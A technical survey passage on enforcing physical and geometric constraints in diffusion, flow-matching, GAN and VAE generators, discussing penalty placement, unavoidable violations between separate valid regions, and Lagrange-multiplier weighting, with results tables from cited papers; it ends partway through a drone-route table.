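The most detailed measurements of this conflict come from models that generate solutions to physical equations. In *Physics-Informed Diffusion Models*, Bastek, Sun and Kochmann (2024) penalise the squared residual, which measures how far a sample is from satisfying the equations. They warn that evaluating it on the predicted endpoint creates "a conflicting objective between the data and residual loss". They also prove that a perfect model minimises both losses if the penalty applies to samples that the model has finished generating from noised training examples. Because full generation takes a lot of computation, they approximate it with two steps.

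The main test was Darcy flow, the movement of a fluid through a porous material. Each of the 10,000 training examples contains maps of the material's permeability and the fluid's pressure. The equation multiplies the permeability by the slope of the pressure, so the average of two solutions is generally not a solution, and Jensen's gap should appear.

The penalty nevertheless reduced the residual of generated samples by a factor of about 100 in both the one-step and two-step versions. The one-step version gave the smaller residual and lengthened training by 23 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for two steps. The conflict did affect the fit to the data. The two-step version's test loss was at first similar to the ordinary model's, while the one-step version reached a similar loss only later. Both penalised models overfitted less than the ordinary one.

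The method probably succeeds partly because Bastek and colleagues weaken the penalty at noisy points, where predictions average over many different solutions. The gain was smaller on a second problem, the design of load-bearing structures. There, the two-step penalty reduced the median residual by 33 per cent for the kinds of support and load in the training data, and by 35 per cent for new kinds.

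Zhang, Wang and Zou (2025), in *Physics-Informed Distillation of Diffusion Models for PDE-Constrained Generation*, argue that the gap is more harmful. They first isolated it in a test with no trained network, using data simple enough that the exact velocity is known. The data lie on two horizontal lines in the plane, with one cluster around −1 on the lower line and another around +1 on the upper line. They guided samples during generation with a constraint evaluated at the predicted endpoint, and compared the result with the exact velocity for the required line.

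The errors were largest in the middle of the path and shrank towards the end. The finished samples had the right horizontal distribution but did not stay on the lines. No network was involved, so training errors can't be the cause. But the test applied a correction during sampling, and a penalty applied during training could behave differently.

Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained a network on solutions of a Stokes problem, which describes the motion of a viscous fluid. Adding the residual of the predicted endpoint to the loss significantly raised the diffusion loss, the part that measures fit to the data. They attribute this to Jensen's gap.

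That explanation is doubtful. Minimising the sum of two losses normally leaves the first loss higher than minimising it alone would, unless both have a minimum in the same place. A Stokes problem in its usual form, with a fixed viscosity, is linear, so averages of solutions also satisfy the equation and the two losses wouldn't conflict for a perfect network. If Zhang and colleagues used this form, the increase must have another cause, such as the derivatives in the residual, which magnify small errors in the network's output.

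### Penalising the output of a distilled model

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose is to keep the penalty out of diffusion training. They first train an ordinary model, the teacher, with no penalty. The teacher turns many noise samples into finished samples by a deterministic path, which gives a collection of matched pairs. A second network, the student, then learns to go from each noise sample z to the teacher's result x in a single pass. This is called distillation. The student's loss is

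‖G(z) − x‖² + λ‖R(G(z))‖²

where G(z) is the student's output and R is the residual. Each noise sample now has a single target rather than a range of possible ones, so the student has nothing to average. If the teacher's samples satisfy the equations, a student that copies them exactly makes both terms zero.

The table gives the results for Darcy flow. The error of the mean compares the average generated sample with the average in the data. The Fréchet distance compares the distributions of the generated samples and the data, using the internal features of a network trained on physical equations. Lower is better for all three scores.

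| Model | Error of the mean (×10⁻²) | Equation error (×10⁻⁴) | Fréchet distance | Network passes per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, no penalty | 0.108 | 1.585 | 0.782 | 100 |
| Penalty on predicted endpoint | 0.515 | 1.236 | 1.983 | 100 |
| Student, penalty on output | 0.112 | 0.226 | 0.754 | 1 |

The penalty on the predicted endpoint reduced the equation error by 22 per cent but made the error of the mean nearly five times as large. The student reduced the equation error by a factor of seven with almost no loss of fidelity. Zhang and colleagues tested distillation and the penalty separately, and found that distillation mainly makes the model faster, while the penalty improves agreement with the equations. An optional refinement adjusts the noise to reduce the residual of the student's output. It lowered the equation error further, to 0.148, but required 80 network passes.

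These results support penalising finished outputs, but the comparison probably exaggerates the harm from penalising predicted endpoints. The middle row shows the method of Bastek and colleagues, whose own Darcy test gave a reduction of about 100-fold, compared with 22 per cent here. The two groups used different networks and error measures. However, Zhang and colleagues report squared errors, which should make a large improvement look even larger. Their version of the method therefore seems to have worked much less well than the original.

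Their results for the Poisson equation also suggest that Jensen's gap was not the only problem. In its usual form, this equation is linear in the two fields that the model generates, so an average of solutions also satisfies it. Yet the penalty on predicted endpoints raised the error of the mean from 0.150 to 0.948. A third test, on Burgers' equation, doesn't help settle the question, because three of the four quality scores listed for this penalty have the same digits as its Poisson scores, probably due to a copying error.

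### Adapting the strength of the penalty

Instead of changing where the penalty applies, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PILD*, change its strength according to how much the residuals vary. They treat the rule as a measurement that should come out as zero. Let S be the total absolute residual of a finished sample, and let b be a tolerance that grows with the noise level. The exact penalty at x_t is

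−log E[e^(−S/b) | x_t]

If every sample the model could generate from x_t is valid, S is always zero, and so is the penalty. The exact formula therefore doesn't penalize a correct model, whatever the shape of the valid set. But computing it would require many finished samples for each training point.

Zeng and colleagues replace these samples with a single estimate, using the same kind of shortened generation as Bastek and colleagues. This leaves some of the averaging problem in place. They then correct for a second error, which comes from replacing the logarithm of an average with an average of logarithms. If S has mean μ and variance σ², the exact penalty is approximately

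μ/b − σ²/(2b²)

Ordinary training uses only the first term, which is too large. To compensate, they replace b with

b + σ²/(2μ)

For example, if b = 1, μ = 2 and σ² = 4, the new tolerance is 2 and the penalty is half as strong. In practice, the program estimates μ and σ² from all the examples in a batch that share a noise level. These estimates therefore mix differences between noisy points with the uncertainty at each point.

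The correction weakens the penalty where residuals vary widely, but the penalty still pulls in the same direction. In the example with 70 per cent of the data at +1, a penalty weight of 0.2 moves the first guess from 0.4 to 0.5. Halving the weight to 0.1 moves the guess only to 0.45, which is still towards the more common value. Zeng and colleagues report better physical accuracy than earlier methods across four data sets. Their method also uses absolute instead of squared residuals and, for some tasks, another loss term, so those gains don't isolate the effect of the adaptive scale.

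### Robot paths and noisy violations

Li and Beeson's penalty applies one step ahead, where even a correct model's output is noisy and likely to break the rule. To allow for this, they add noise to valid training paths and measure the average violation at each noise level. They then divide the penalty by this average:

L = L_data + λ·(violation one step ahead)/(violation of equally noisy valid data)

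If noisy valid paths have an average violation of 5 at one noise level and 0.1 at another, the same violation counts 50 times as much at the second level. The penalty therefore acts mainly near the end of generation, when the path should be almost clean.

Dividing the model's violations by those of noisy valid data still penalizes a perfect model. Its violations match the data's, so the ratio is about 1, whereas subtracting would give about 0. The model can therefore lower the loss by making its intermediate paths more valid than they should be. The reweighting limits this conflict at high noise levels but doesn't remove it.

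Li and Beeson tested the method on two problems with obstacles. In the tabletop problem, the tip of a robot arm moves from the centre of a table to a corner while avoiding four round obstacles. In the other, two cars drive to their goals without hitting two obstacles or each other. The total violation includes missed goals as well as collisions, so the results don't show how much of the change comes from forbidden regions.

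| Problem and model | Valid samples per thousand | Mean violation | Violation that the best quarter stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop, no penalty | 8.5 | 4.73 | 0.11 |
| Tabletop, penalty | 58.3 | 4.80 | 0.04 |
| Two cars, no penalty | 0 | 10.99 | 1.98 |
| Two cars, penalty | 0.4 | 2.72 | 0.54 |

On the tabletop, the penalty made valid samples almost seven times as common, but about 94 per cent of samples were still invalid. The mean violation did not improve. Valid samples contribute zero to that mean, so the average violation among invalid samples must have risen, from 4.77 to 5.10. This increase is small compared with the spread between samples and may be chance. The penalty seems to have made nearly valid paths valid but done little to improve the worst ones.

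With the two cars, the mean violation fell by 75 per cent, but only 0.4 samples per thousand were fully valid. The standard deviation of the violations was 20 with the penalty and 36 without it, so a few very bad paths strongly influence the means.

The extra valid samples brought no clear practical gain when Li and Beeson used the generated paths as starting guesses for a conventional solver. The solver's median time was 1.36 with the penalty and 1.37 without it on the tabletop, and 15.33 with it and 15.61 without it for the cars. Training with the penalty took 14 to 55 hours, compared with 3 to 8 hours for the ordinary model. Li and Beeson attribute most of the difference to simulating the robots' motion and measuring violations in noisy data. Generation takes the same time for both models.

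The penalty also changed how the model's samples were split between valid routes. In two of the tabletop layouts that Li and Beeson illustrate, a path can pass above or below the obstacles, and one opening is wider. The penalised model sent more of its samples through the wider opening, while the ordinary model didn't favour it. Li and Beeson present this as an advantage, and it may be one for a robot, but it is also a loss of fidelity if the training data used both routes about equally. A likely cause is that noise pushes a path into an obstacle more often when the gap is narrow. A penalty on noisy paths would then discourage the narrow route even when the finished path is valid. Counting the paths through each opening in the training data and in both models' samples would show how large the shift is.

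## Continuous generators and separate valid regions

When forbidden areas split the valid set into separate regions, a continuous generator that reaches more than one region always produces some invalid samples. A penalty can reduce their number, but the easiest way to do so may be to stop generating samples in one of the valid regions. With averaged predictions, by contrast, a model with no violations can exist, and the difficulty is training it without distorting it.

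### Why some samples must land in the gap

If the noise input moves in a straight line between two points that a continuous generator maps to separate valid regions, the output has to cross the forbidden gap. Any noise point that gives an output inside the gap is surrounded by a small ball of points that do the same. Gaussian noise gives every such ball a positive probability, so the generator produces forbidden samples with positive probability.

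The minimum violation rate depends on how steep the generator is. Suppose x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1 are valid and everything in between is forbidden. The generator turns a standard normal number z into a sample G(z), and its slope never exceeds L, its Lipschitz constant. To carry the output across a gap of width 1, z has to move by at least 1/L. If the two regions receive equal shares of the samples, this stretch of noise runs at best from −1/(2L) to 1/(2L), so the share of samples in the gap is at least

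2Φ(1/(2L)) − 1 ≈ 0.4/L

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x.

| Steepest slope L | Smallest possible share in the gap (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38 |
| 5 | 8.0 |
| 50 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 0.08 |

A gap twice as wide needs twice the slope to keep the same share.

Extra dimensions don't help. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, prove that if a share a of the samples lies in some set, the share within distance r of that set is at least

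Φ(r/L + Φ⁻¹(a))

If the set is one valid region and r is the width of the gap, this gives the same 8 per cent for L = 5, in any number of dimensions. The proof uses the fact that, of all cuts that divide Gaussian noise in the same proportions, a flat one leaves the least probability close to the cut.

Salmona and colleagues also give a lower bound on the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the data assign to any one set. For two equally common regions separated by a gap of width 1, the distance is at least Φ(1/(2L)) − ½, or about 4 per cent when L = 5. This bound is half the figure from the gap calculation, but it also applies to generators that split their samples unevenly.

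The number of regions also matters, but its effect grows slowly. Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models*, study m equally common regions at similar distances from one another. If the noise has at least m − 1 dimensions and the generator is steep enough, their lower bound on the share of invalid samples grows like √(log m). Going from 2 regions to 100 raises the bound by a factor of about 2.6.

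### Steep maps are hard to train

With L = 50, a change of 0.02 in the noise can move a sample across the gap. A small change in the parameters shifts where this jump happens, and the samples near it switch from one region to the other. This makes training sensitive where the penalty requires precision. A network's slope is also at most the product of its layers' slopes, so a steep map requires large weights, which common training methods discourage.

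If the data are two equally common Gaussian modes with standard deviation σ, whose centres are a distance D apart, Salmona and colleagues show that an exact match requires

L ≥ σ·exp(D²/(8σ²))

For σ = 1, the required slope is about 7 when D = 4 and about 3,000 when D = 8. One of their tests used D = 20, which would require a slope of about 5 × 10²¹. An approximate match needs a far smaller slope. With a slope of about 560, the share of samples more than three standard deviations inside the gap could be kept to 1 per cent.

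The experiments on this problem used two kinds of single-pass generator, a GAN and a variational autoencoder (VAE). In a VAE, an encoder compresses each example into a short code, and a decoder turns codes, including random ones, back into examples. The VAE produced both modes but put many samples between them, while the GAN put few there but missed parts of the data. Across a range of distances, both models put about as few samples between the modes as their slopes allowed.

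Longer training made the VAE's decoder steeper, but only roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of passes through the data. Adding layers also helped the VAE but made the GAN unstable. Spectral normalisation, a common way to stabilise GANs, limits the generator's slope to 1. With this limit, the GAN concentrated on one mode instead of filling the space between the two. When Salmona and colleagues raised the limit to about 5, 15 and 25, the GAN began to produce both modes but became more prone to mode collapse, in which a model produces little of the data's variety.

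### Diffusion and flow models

A diffusion model in the same test separated the modes with a network much less steep than the GAN's generator. Salmona and colleagues suggest this is because generation applies the network many times, so small stretches multiply. In a flow whose velocity has slope at most K, the distance between two nearby points can grow by a factor of up to e^K between t = 0 and t = 1. A total slope of 50 therefore needs a velocity slope of only about 3.9.

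The data with values −1 and +1 from the discussion of averaged predictions show where the steepness goes. For equally common values, the slope of the perfect velocity at x_t = 0 is

(t/(1−t)² − 1)/(1−t)

This slope is 2 at t = 0.5 and 890 at t = 0.9. But by t = 0.9 the points cluster around −0.9 and 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so almost none are near zero. Most samples move to one side while the required slope is still moderate, so errors in the steepest part affect few of them. *Distribution estimation via Flow Matching with Lipschitz guarantees* (2025) proves that no single limit on the slope holds for every data distribution.

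Generating a sample in many steps makes the gap between valid regions easier to cross, but the generator still has to cross it, because a flow whose velocity has bounded slope is a continuous map. Adding fresh noise at every step doesn't change this, since all the noise together forms one longer Gaussian vector. *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* (2026) describes the result as thin filaments of samples between the modes, which could represent physically impossible states such as a particle inside a barrier. Thinning the filaments requires a steeper velocity, which makes the path slow and unstable to compute.

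In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on data from three narrow Gaussian modes at 1, 2 and 3. They generated 100 million points from each model, and a small share fell between neighbouring modes, where there were practically no training data. The true direction of denoising changes almost abruptly between two modes, but the network learned a smoother change.

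The share of samples in the gap fell with more training data and with more generation steps. It also fell when Aithal and colleagues moved one mode farther away, whereas a wider gap makes the problem worse for a single-pass generator with a fixed slope. This is probably because distant modes separate earlier in generation, which leaves more steps to move samples out of the gap. Salmona and colleagues' finding that diffusion models escape the limit is therefore a good approximation, since the violation rate is small but not zero.

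*Morphological Flow Matching* (Fall, Diop and Daoudi, 2026) reports a comparison in which the number of steps has a large effect. The data come from eight Gaussian modes on a circle of radius 5. The table gives the MMD between 2,000 generated samples and 2,000 data points, averaged over five training runs. The MMD between two independent sets of data points is 0.067.

| Model | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
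|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching | 1.767 | 0.111 | 0.074 |
| Flow matching with optimally paired noise and data | 0.161 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| Map that can jump | 0.070 | – | – |

Ordinary flow matching with one step sends almost all samples to the centre of the circle, as its first predicted endpoint would suggest. Pairing each data point with nearby noise removes much of the averaging, but one step still leaves bridges of samples between neighbouring modes. The last model uses the slope of a learned function with kinks, so its output can change abruptly. It separates the modes in one step, leaving only a few isolated points between them. Fall and colleagues also tried smooth versions of that function, which did worse in all 20 combinations of data set and training run. This supports continuity as the cause of the bridges, although samples with an MMD close to that of real data could still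 include a very thin bridge.

### Two ways to satisfy the penalty

For a single-pass generator, a hinge penalty pushes samples in the left half of the gap to the left and those in the right half to the right. If the network can make both changes, its map from noise to samples becomes steeper across the gap, and fewer samples land there. If it can't, the penalty can still fall when the range of noise values that maps into the gap shifts to where noise is less likely, which leaves one region with fewer samples.

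Suppose 5 per cent of the data are in the left region and 95 per cent in the right, again with a gap of width 1. The table compares a starting model with two others that have the same violation rate.

| Model | Slope in the gap | Left region (%) | Gap (%) | Right region (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 93.9 |
| Steeper map | 50 | 4.9 | 0.21 | 94.9 |
| Crossing moved left | 5 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 99.5 |

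Both changes reduce violations tenfold. The steeper map also matches the data better, while the other model has almost lost the smaller region. Their violation rates are identical, but counting the samples in each valid region would show the difference. Among 2,000 samples, the left region would contain about 98 with the steeper map and about 5 with the other model.

The penalty itself contributes to the loss of the smaller region. In the starting model, the right half of the gap contains about 18 per cent more samples than the left half because the noise is denser on that side, so the penalty's net push is to the right, towards the larger region. With two equal regions the pushes balance, but any small shift makes one side denser and the imbalance grows. Only the data loss holds the crossing in place.

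A generator trained with a penalty can keep all the valid regions. In Huan and colleagues' two-box test, the distance from the data fell slightly with the penalty. Dropping a box should have raised that distance sharply, so the generator probably kept both.

### Mode loss when training on invalid examples

Regenwetter and colleagues measured how much such training can reduce fidelity. They assume that examples of valid and invalid designs are available, but no formula for the violation. The simplest method trains a classifier on both kinds of example, freezes it, and adds to the generator's loss the logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability that a design is invalid. A second method gives the invalid examples to a GAN's discriminator as additional fakes.

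They tested these methods on two problems in the plane. In one, valid points are spread evenly around many circular forbidden regions. In the other, the data form clusters, each with a forbidden centre. Fidelity is an F1 score (higher is better) that combines how closely samples resemble the data with how much of the data they cover. Each figure is an average over six training runs.

| Model | Circles: invalid (%) | Circles: F1 | Clusters: invalid (%) | Clusters: F1 |
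|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 14.19 | 0.751 | 25.51 | 0.397 |
| VAE, classifier penalty | 0.06 | 0.345 | 0.05 | 0.458 |
| GAN | 4.39 | 0.859 | 8.32 | 0.596 |
| GAN, classifier penalty | 2.22 | 0.749 | 1.06 | 0.609 |
| GAN, invalid examples as fakes | 0.52 | 0.754 | 0.25 | 0.493 |
| GAN, three classes and diversity term | 0.73 | 0.830 | 0.40 | 0.700 |

On the circles, the classifier penalty removed almost all of the VAE's violations but cut its F1 score by more than half. A separate diversity measure also got worse. On the clusters, the same penalty removed violations and improved the score, so having several forbidden regions doesn't determine whether the penalty lowers the score.

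The valid region around the circles is connected unless the circles join to form a barrier, so the generator's continuity need not cause this loss of fidelity. The form of the penalty is a more likely cause. A hinge penalty reaches zero at the boundary and stays there, but the logarithmic penalty keeps falling as a sample moves deeper into the valid region. Reducing the estimated probability of invalidity from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent lowers the logarithmic penalty as much as reducing it from 100 per cent to 1 per cent. Training therefore favours concentrating samples where this probability is lowest, far from the data near the circles.

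The last row of the table is the remedy that Regenwetter and colleagues propose. The discriminator learns to tell valid data, invalid data and generated samples apart as three classes. A diversity term is then added to the loss:

−(1/B)·log det S

Here B is the number of samples in a batch, and the matrix S holds the similarity of every pair. If two samples are nearly identical, two rows of S are nearly equal, so the determinant of S is close to zero and the term is large.

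On the circles, most of the gain came from the three classes, because F1 was already 0.829 without the diversity term. On the clusters, the term raised F1 from 0.627 to 0.794 at its highest weight, but invalid samples also rose from 0.33 to 0.55 per cent. Samples that spread out to cover the data also come closer to the forbidden regions. The trade-off was worse for the GAN that treated invalid examples as fakes: on the circles, the same weight raised its F1 from 0.754 to 0.836 but increased its share of invalid samples from 0.52 to 2.94 per cent.

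### Bending paths around a hole

Baheri's three obstacles are holes in a single valid region, so continuity doesn't force any violations. A continuous generator must put at least a few samples between the three modes, but these samples can go around the obstacles. The obstacles block the direct routes from the origin, so a penalty would have to bend those routes.

Cadena and Merlo (2026), in *CHORD*, test this kind of bending directly. Their method trains a VAE on valid designs and penalises the designs that lie between them. It takes the codes z_a and z_b of two valid designs, decodes points on the straight line between the codes, and adds their average violation to the loss:

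L = L_VAE + λ·E[ℓ(D((1−α)·z_a + α·z_b))]

D is the decoder, and α is a random position along the line. The decoder also receives a list of requested properties, blended in the same way. The penalty changes the decoder but not the encoder.

The simplest test uses a valid region shaped like a C, which is a thin ring with a wedge cut out of one side, around a forbidden disc. Each code is a single number. After training, Cadena and Merlo chose pairs of valid points from opposite halves of the C and checked the middle part of the decoded path between them. Over 13 training runs, 65 per cent of the points in this middle part were valid with the penalty and 21 per cent without it, with standard errors of 3 and 2 percentage points. The penalised paths curved around the disc, while the others tended to cut across it.

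This is strong evidence that a penalty can work on a connected, non-convex valid set, but it covers paths between chosen designs, not the violation rate of random samples. About a third of the points checked were still invalid, even though a completely valid path exists.

A second test has four separate valid regions in 16 dimensions, one for each of four mechanisms. A design is valid only if one mechanism has at least 85 per cent of the total weight. Every continuous path between regions passes through a tie, where no mechanism has more than half the weight, so every such path includes invalid designs.

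| Model | Valid points in the middle of the path (%) |
|---|---|
| VAE, no requested properties | 0 |
| VAE, no requested properties, penalty | 100 |
| VAE with requested properties | 23 |
| VAE with requested properties, penalty | 81 |

The model with the perfect score produces nearly the same design everywhere. This satisfies the penalty and gives a violation rate of zero along the path, but it makes interpolation useless. The model in the last row gives more varied designs. Its score does not contradict the connectedness argument, because the test checks only separate points along each path, and a steep decoder can cross the gap between valid regions without any checked point landing in it.

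Cadena and Merlo also applied the method to stellarators, fusion devices that confine hot plasma in twisted magnetic fields. They interpolated between two families of plasma shapes and checked every result with a physics simulator. Without the penalty, 48 to 50 per cent of the designs in the middle of the path were valid, depending on the length of the code. Adding the penalty alone lowered this share. The share rose to between 65 and 81 per cent only when they also repeatedly replaced the requested properties with those predicted for the decoded design. Without the penalty, this replacement reduced the share to between 25 and 35 per cent.

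This is a second case, besides Baheri's, in which a penalty produced more invalid outputs. The penalty here has a gradient, so a missing gradient can't explain the result. But Cadena and Merlo do not identify a geometric cause or establish that the two families lie in separate valid regions. The penalty also measures the size of violations predicted by a neural network, while the test counts designs that fail in the simulator, so one could fall while the other rises.

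In another stellarator task, the penalty helped without any adjustment of the requested properties. Cadena and Merlo trained models to fill four gaps between earlier sets of optimised designs. The penalty raised the share of valid designs near the middle of every gap, including from 4.6 to 48.7 per cent in the hardest one. In the first task, however, adding the penalty and the adjustment to a flow-matching model did not raise its share of valid designs above the 60 per cent it had reached without them.

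## The weight of the penalty and its competition with other terms

Researchers usually choose the weight of a training penalty in advance and keep it fixed. If the weight is too small, the model still produces violations, and if it is too large, the model fits the data poorly. For some models, no weight in between gives a reasonable compromise. Other terms in the loss, such as one that penalizes energy use, can also cancel the penalty's effect.

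Let D be the data loss and V the average violation, so that training minimises D + λV. A badly chosen weight can't by itself raise V. Suppose the best model without a penalty has values D_0 and V_0, and the best model with weight λ has D_λ and V_λ. Then

D_λ + λV_λ ≤ D_0 + λV_0

D_0 ≤ D_λ

Together these give V_λ ≤ V_0 for any number of forbidden regions of any shape. If the average violation did rise in Baheri's three-obstacle test, either training did not find the best model or the penalty acted on something other than the finished samples. The violation rate can rise even when the average violation falls, because a penalty can replace a few deep violations with many shallow ones.

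### Trade-offs that a fixed weight cannot settle

The trade-off curve of a model family gives the lowest data loss that the family can reach at each level of violation. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, analyse a case where this curve is a quarter circle:

D² + V² = 1, with D and V between 0 and 1

The two extremes are an accurate model, which fits the data perfectly (D = 0) but has V = 1, and a valid model, which never breaks the rule (V = 0) but has D = 1. If a violation of up to 0.6 is acceptable, the best choice is the compromise with D = 0.8 and V = 0.6. The table shows the loss D + λV for all three models.

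| Weight λ | Accurate model | Compromise | Valid model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1 |

The accurate model has the lowest loss when λ is below 1, and the valid model does when λ is above 1, so training fits either the data or the rule at the expense of the other. No value of λ gives the lowest loss to the compromise or any other point between the two ends. At λ = 0.75 the slope of the loss along the curve is zero at the compromise, but this point is the maximum.

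Both ends of the curve are local minima for every positive weight, so the starting point of gradient descent can matter more than the weight. At λ = 0.75, gradient descent along the curve ends at V = 0 if it starts with V below 0.6, and at V = 1 if it starts above 0.6.

Fixed weights work well on a curve that bends the other way, such as the lower-left part of the circle (1−D)² + (1−V)² = 1. There, a weight of 0.75 gives D = 0.2 and V = 0.4, and raising it to 2 moves the model smoothly to about D = 0.55 and V = 0.11. Ramirez and colleagues explain that, in general, a fixed weight can reach only the points of the curve that lie on its convex envelope, the edge of the smallest convex region around it. Finding out in advance which way the curve bends would require solving the constrained problem.

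Even on a favourable curve, finding a suitable penalty weight can be slow. Ramirez and colleagues describe a network in which at least half the parameters had to be zero, and a bisection search needed seven full training runs to find a suitable weight. Korshunova, in *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?*, makes a similar complaint about weighted sums of losses in general.

### Mixing models straightens the curve

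Suppose a program picks a model at random before generating each sample, using the accurate model 60 per cent of the time and the valid model 40 per cent. The average violation is linear in the distribution, so the mixture's violation is 0.6. If the data loss D averages in the same way, it is 0.4, half that of the single model with the same violation. If the data loss is convex over distributions, as the squared MMD is, it is 0.4 or less. Mixing therefore replaces the quarter circle with a straight line or a curve that bends toward lower loss.

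So the quarter circle can arise only in a family that doesn't contain mixtures of its own members. If all the training data are valid and the family includes the data distribution, there is no trade-off, because the same model minimises both D and V. A real network is between these two cases. It can use part of its noise input as the coin, but a continuous network then needs a steep switch between the two behaviours.

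Even when the trade-off is a straight line, a fixed weight cannot select a level of violation between the two ends. At λ = 1 every mixture of the ends has the same loss, and at any other weight one of the two ends has the lowest loss.

### Adjusting the weight during training

The alternative is to state the acceptable violation ε directly and minimise D subject to V ≤ ε. The weight becomes a Lagrange multiplier, which the training program updates with a step size η:

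λ ← max(0, λ + η(V − ε))

The weight rises while the violation is above ε and falls while it is below. Setting η = 0 gives a fixed weight.

The duality gap is the difference between two numbers. The first is the lowest D that a single model can reach while obeying the constraint, which is 0.8 on the quarter circle with ε = 0.6. The second is the dual value, found by minimising D + λ(V − ε) for each λ and taking the highest of these minimums. On the quarter circle, the highest minimum is 0.4, at λ = 1. The gap is therefore 0.4, which here is exactly the amount by which mixing lowers D.

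Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, showed that this gap is small for expressive models. Their theorem concerns classifiers and regression models. If the model can be any function in a large enough class, the gap is zero under mild conditions, even when the losses are not convex. Such a class contains functions that behave like one model on some inputs and like another on the rest, which does the same job as tossing a coin. For a network trained on a finite data set, the gap is at most

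(1 + Δ)(Mν + ζ)

Here ν measures how badly the network approximates averages of functions it can represent, and it is small for a large network. M is how fast the losses change with the network's output, ζ is the error from limited data, and Δ is the size of the multipliers.

The theorem assumes that each loss is an average over separate inputs. This holds for a penalty on predicted endpoints but not for one on finished samples, because each finished sample depends on the network's output at many successive points. The theorem also requires a model that satisfies the constraint strictly, which is impossible when ε = 0 because a violation function is never negative. For the same reason, the update can then raise λ but never lower it.

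The algorithm of Chamon and colleagues trains the network almost to the minimum for the current λ, measures the violation, updates λ and repeats. Their guarantee on both data loss and violation covers a network chosen at random from all those saved during training, not the last one. On the quarter circle, λ would stay near 1 while training alternated between the two ends. About 60 per cent of the saved networks would be accurate and 40 per cent valid, so the average violation would be 0.6, although no single network would have that violation.

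In practice, researchers usually update λ while the network is still training. On a curve like the quarter circle, this oscillates, as Korshunova shows in a follow-up post. The weight keeps rising until the model obeys the rule, by which time it is so large that the model moves far past the target. The weight then drifts back down and the cycle repeats. The remedy, which Platt and Barr introduced in 1988, is damping. It replaces the weight λ with

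λ + c(V − ε)

so that the extra push disappears as soon as V reaches ε. For the compromise on the quarter circle, a short calculation shows that c must exceed 1.95 to turn the peak in the loss into a minimum. Ramirez and colleagues recovered the right solution at every constraint level they tried, provided the damping was strong enough.

An adjustable weight can also be large early in training and small later, unlike a fixed one. When Chamon and colleagues trained an image classifier to resist small malicious changes to its input, the adjustable weight, or multiplier, rose above 200 early in training and ended between 0 and 0.5. Their method needed two to five times as many passes through the data as ordinary training on altered images.

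### Multipliers for generative models

Khalafi, Ding and Ribeiro (2024), in *Constrained Diffusion Models via Dual Training*, apply multipliers to diffusion models. Their constraints don't describe forbidden regions. They require the model to stay close to chosen reference data, such as images of a rare class. Over distributions this problem is convex and has no duality gap, and the best model generates a mixture of the original data q and the reference data q_i:

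(q + Σλ_i·q_i)/(1 + Σλ_i)

The exact result no longer holds over network parameters. Khalafi and colleagues bound the remaining error by terms that shrink with more generation steps, a richer network and more accurate denoising. They tested the method on handwritten digits after making 4, 5 and 7 rare in the training data. The constraint made the model generate these digits more often and lowered the Fréchet distance between generated and real images from 15.9 to 13.4.

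Constraints like these could keep a penalty from emptying a small valid region, if the reference data are examples from that region. They would do little to prevent violations, because they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly the model's probabilities fit the reference data. A model that matches the reference data, except that 1 per cent of its samples fall in a forbidden region, has a divergence of only −log(0.99), or about 0.01.

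*Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (2025) fine-tunes a trained model so that chosen averages over its samples reach target values, while keeping the model close to the original. One version combines multipliers with a squared violation term, much like damping. The method changes how probable each sampled output is instead of moving the output down the slope of a violation function. It therefore needs only a yes-or-no test of validity, and places where an output could get stuck on that slope don't matter. But it can learn only from violations that appear among its samples, so rare ones remain hard to remove.

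Two papers from 2026 adjust the multipliers during generation instead of training. Hadou, Uslu and Ribeiro (2026), in *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference*, train a network that takes the multiplier as an input, then update the multiplier after each denoising step according to the estimated violation. They prove that the samples approach those of a generator given the ideal multiplier, apart from a remaining bias. Their constraints apply to averages over many samples. *Constrained Flow Matching via Lagrangian Dual Flows* (2026) instead gives each sample its own multipliers and leaves the trained model unchanged.

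### Problems that remain with an adjustable weight

The multiplier λ only scales the penalty. If the penalty has no gradient, raising λ doesn't reduce the violation, so λ rises indefinitely. λ also rises indefinitely if the tolerance ε is below the smallest violation that a continuous generator can achieve when the valid regions are separate.

If the penalty acts on averaged predictions, a larger weight can make the model worse. In the earlier example with unequal shares of −1 and +1, a multiplier that kept rising until every predicted endpoint was valid would shift more and more samples away from the rarer value. The constraint V ≤ ε does not prevent a generator from dropping a valid region either, because dropping it can lower V.

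The constraint also applies to an average, so individual samples can still break the rule. *Constraint-Aware Flow Matching* criticizes training with physical equations in the loss for this reason. Similarly, when one multiplier covers the total violation of several regions, low violations in most of them can hide a high one in another. Giving each region its own multiplier would fix this, but a single batch may contain very few violations per region, so each update would have to average over many batches.

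### A drone that must also fly smoothly

In the drone experiments of Aghazadeh and colleagues, other goals compete with a no-fly penalty. To evaluate the penalty, the training program computes the finished position by following the network's velocity for eight steps, using the network four times per step. This avoids the problem of averaged predictions.

One test uses an artificial map on which demand for the drone is highest around two points, (−0.3, 0) and (0.3, 0). The map has one no-fly disc, with centre (0.5, −0.5) and radius 0.2. A second penalty discourages sharp bends in the function that turns the simple input route into the drone's route, which tends to reduce acceleration. Coverage again measures how closely the distribution of the drone's time across the map matches the demand. The researchers trained each version once.

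| Penalties | Route inside the zone (%) | Coverage | Acceleration energy relative to input route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.89 | 1.77 |
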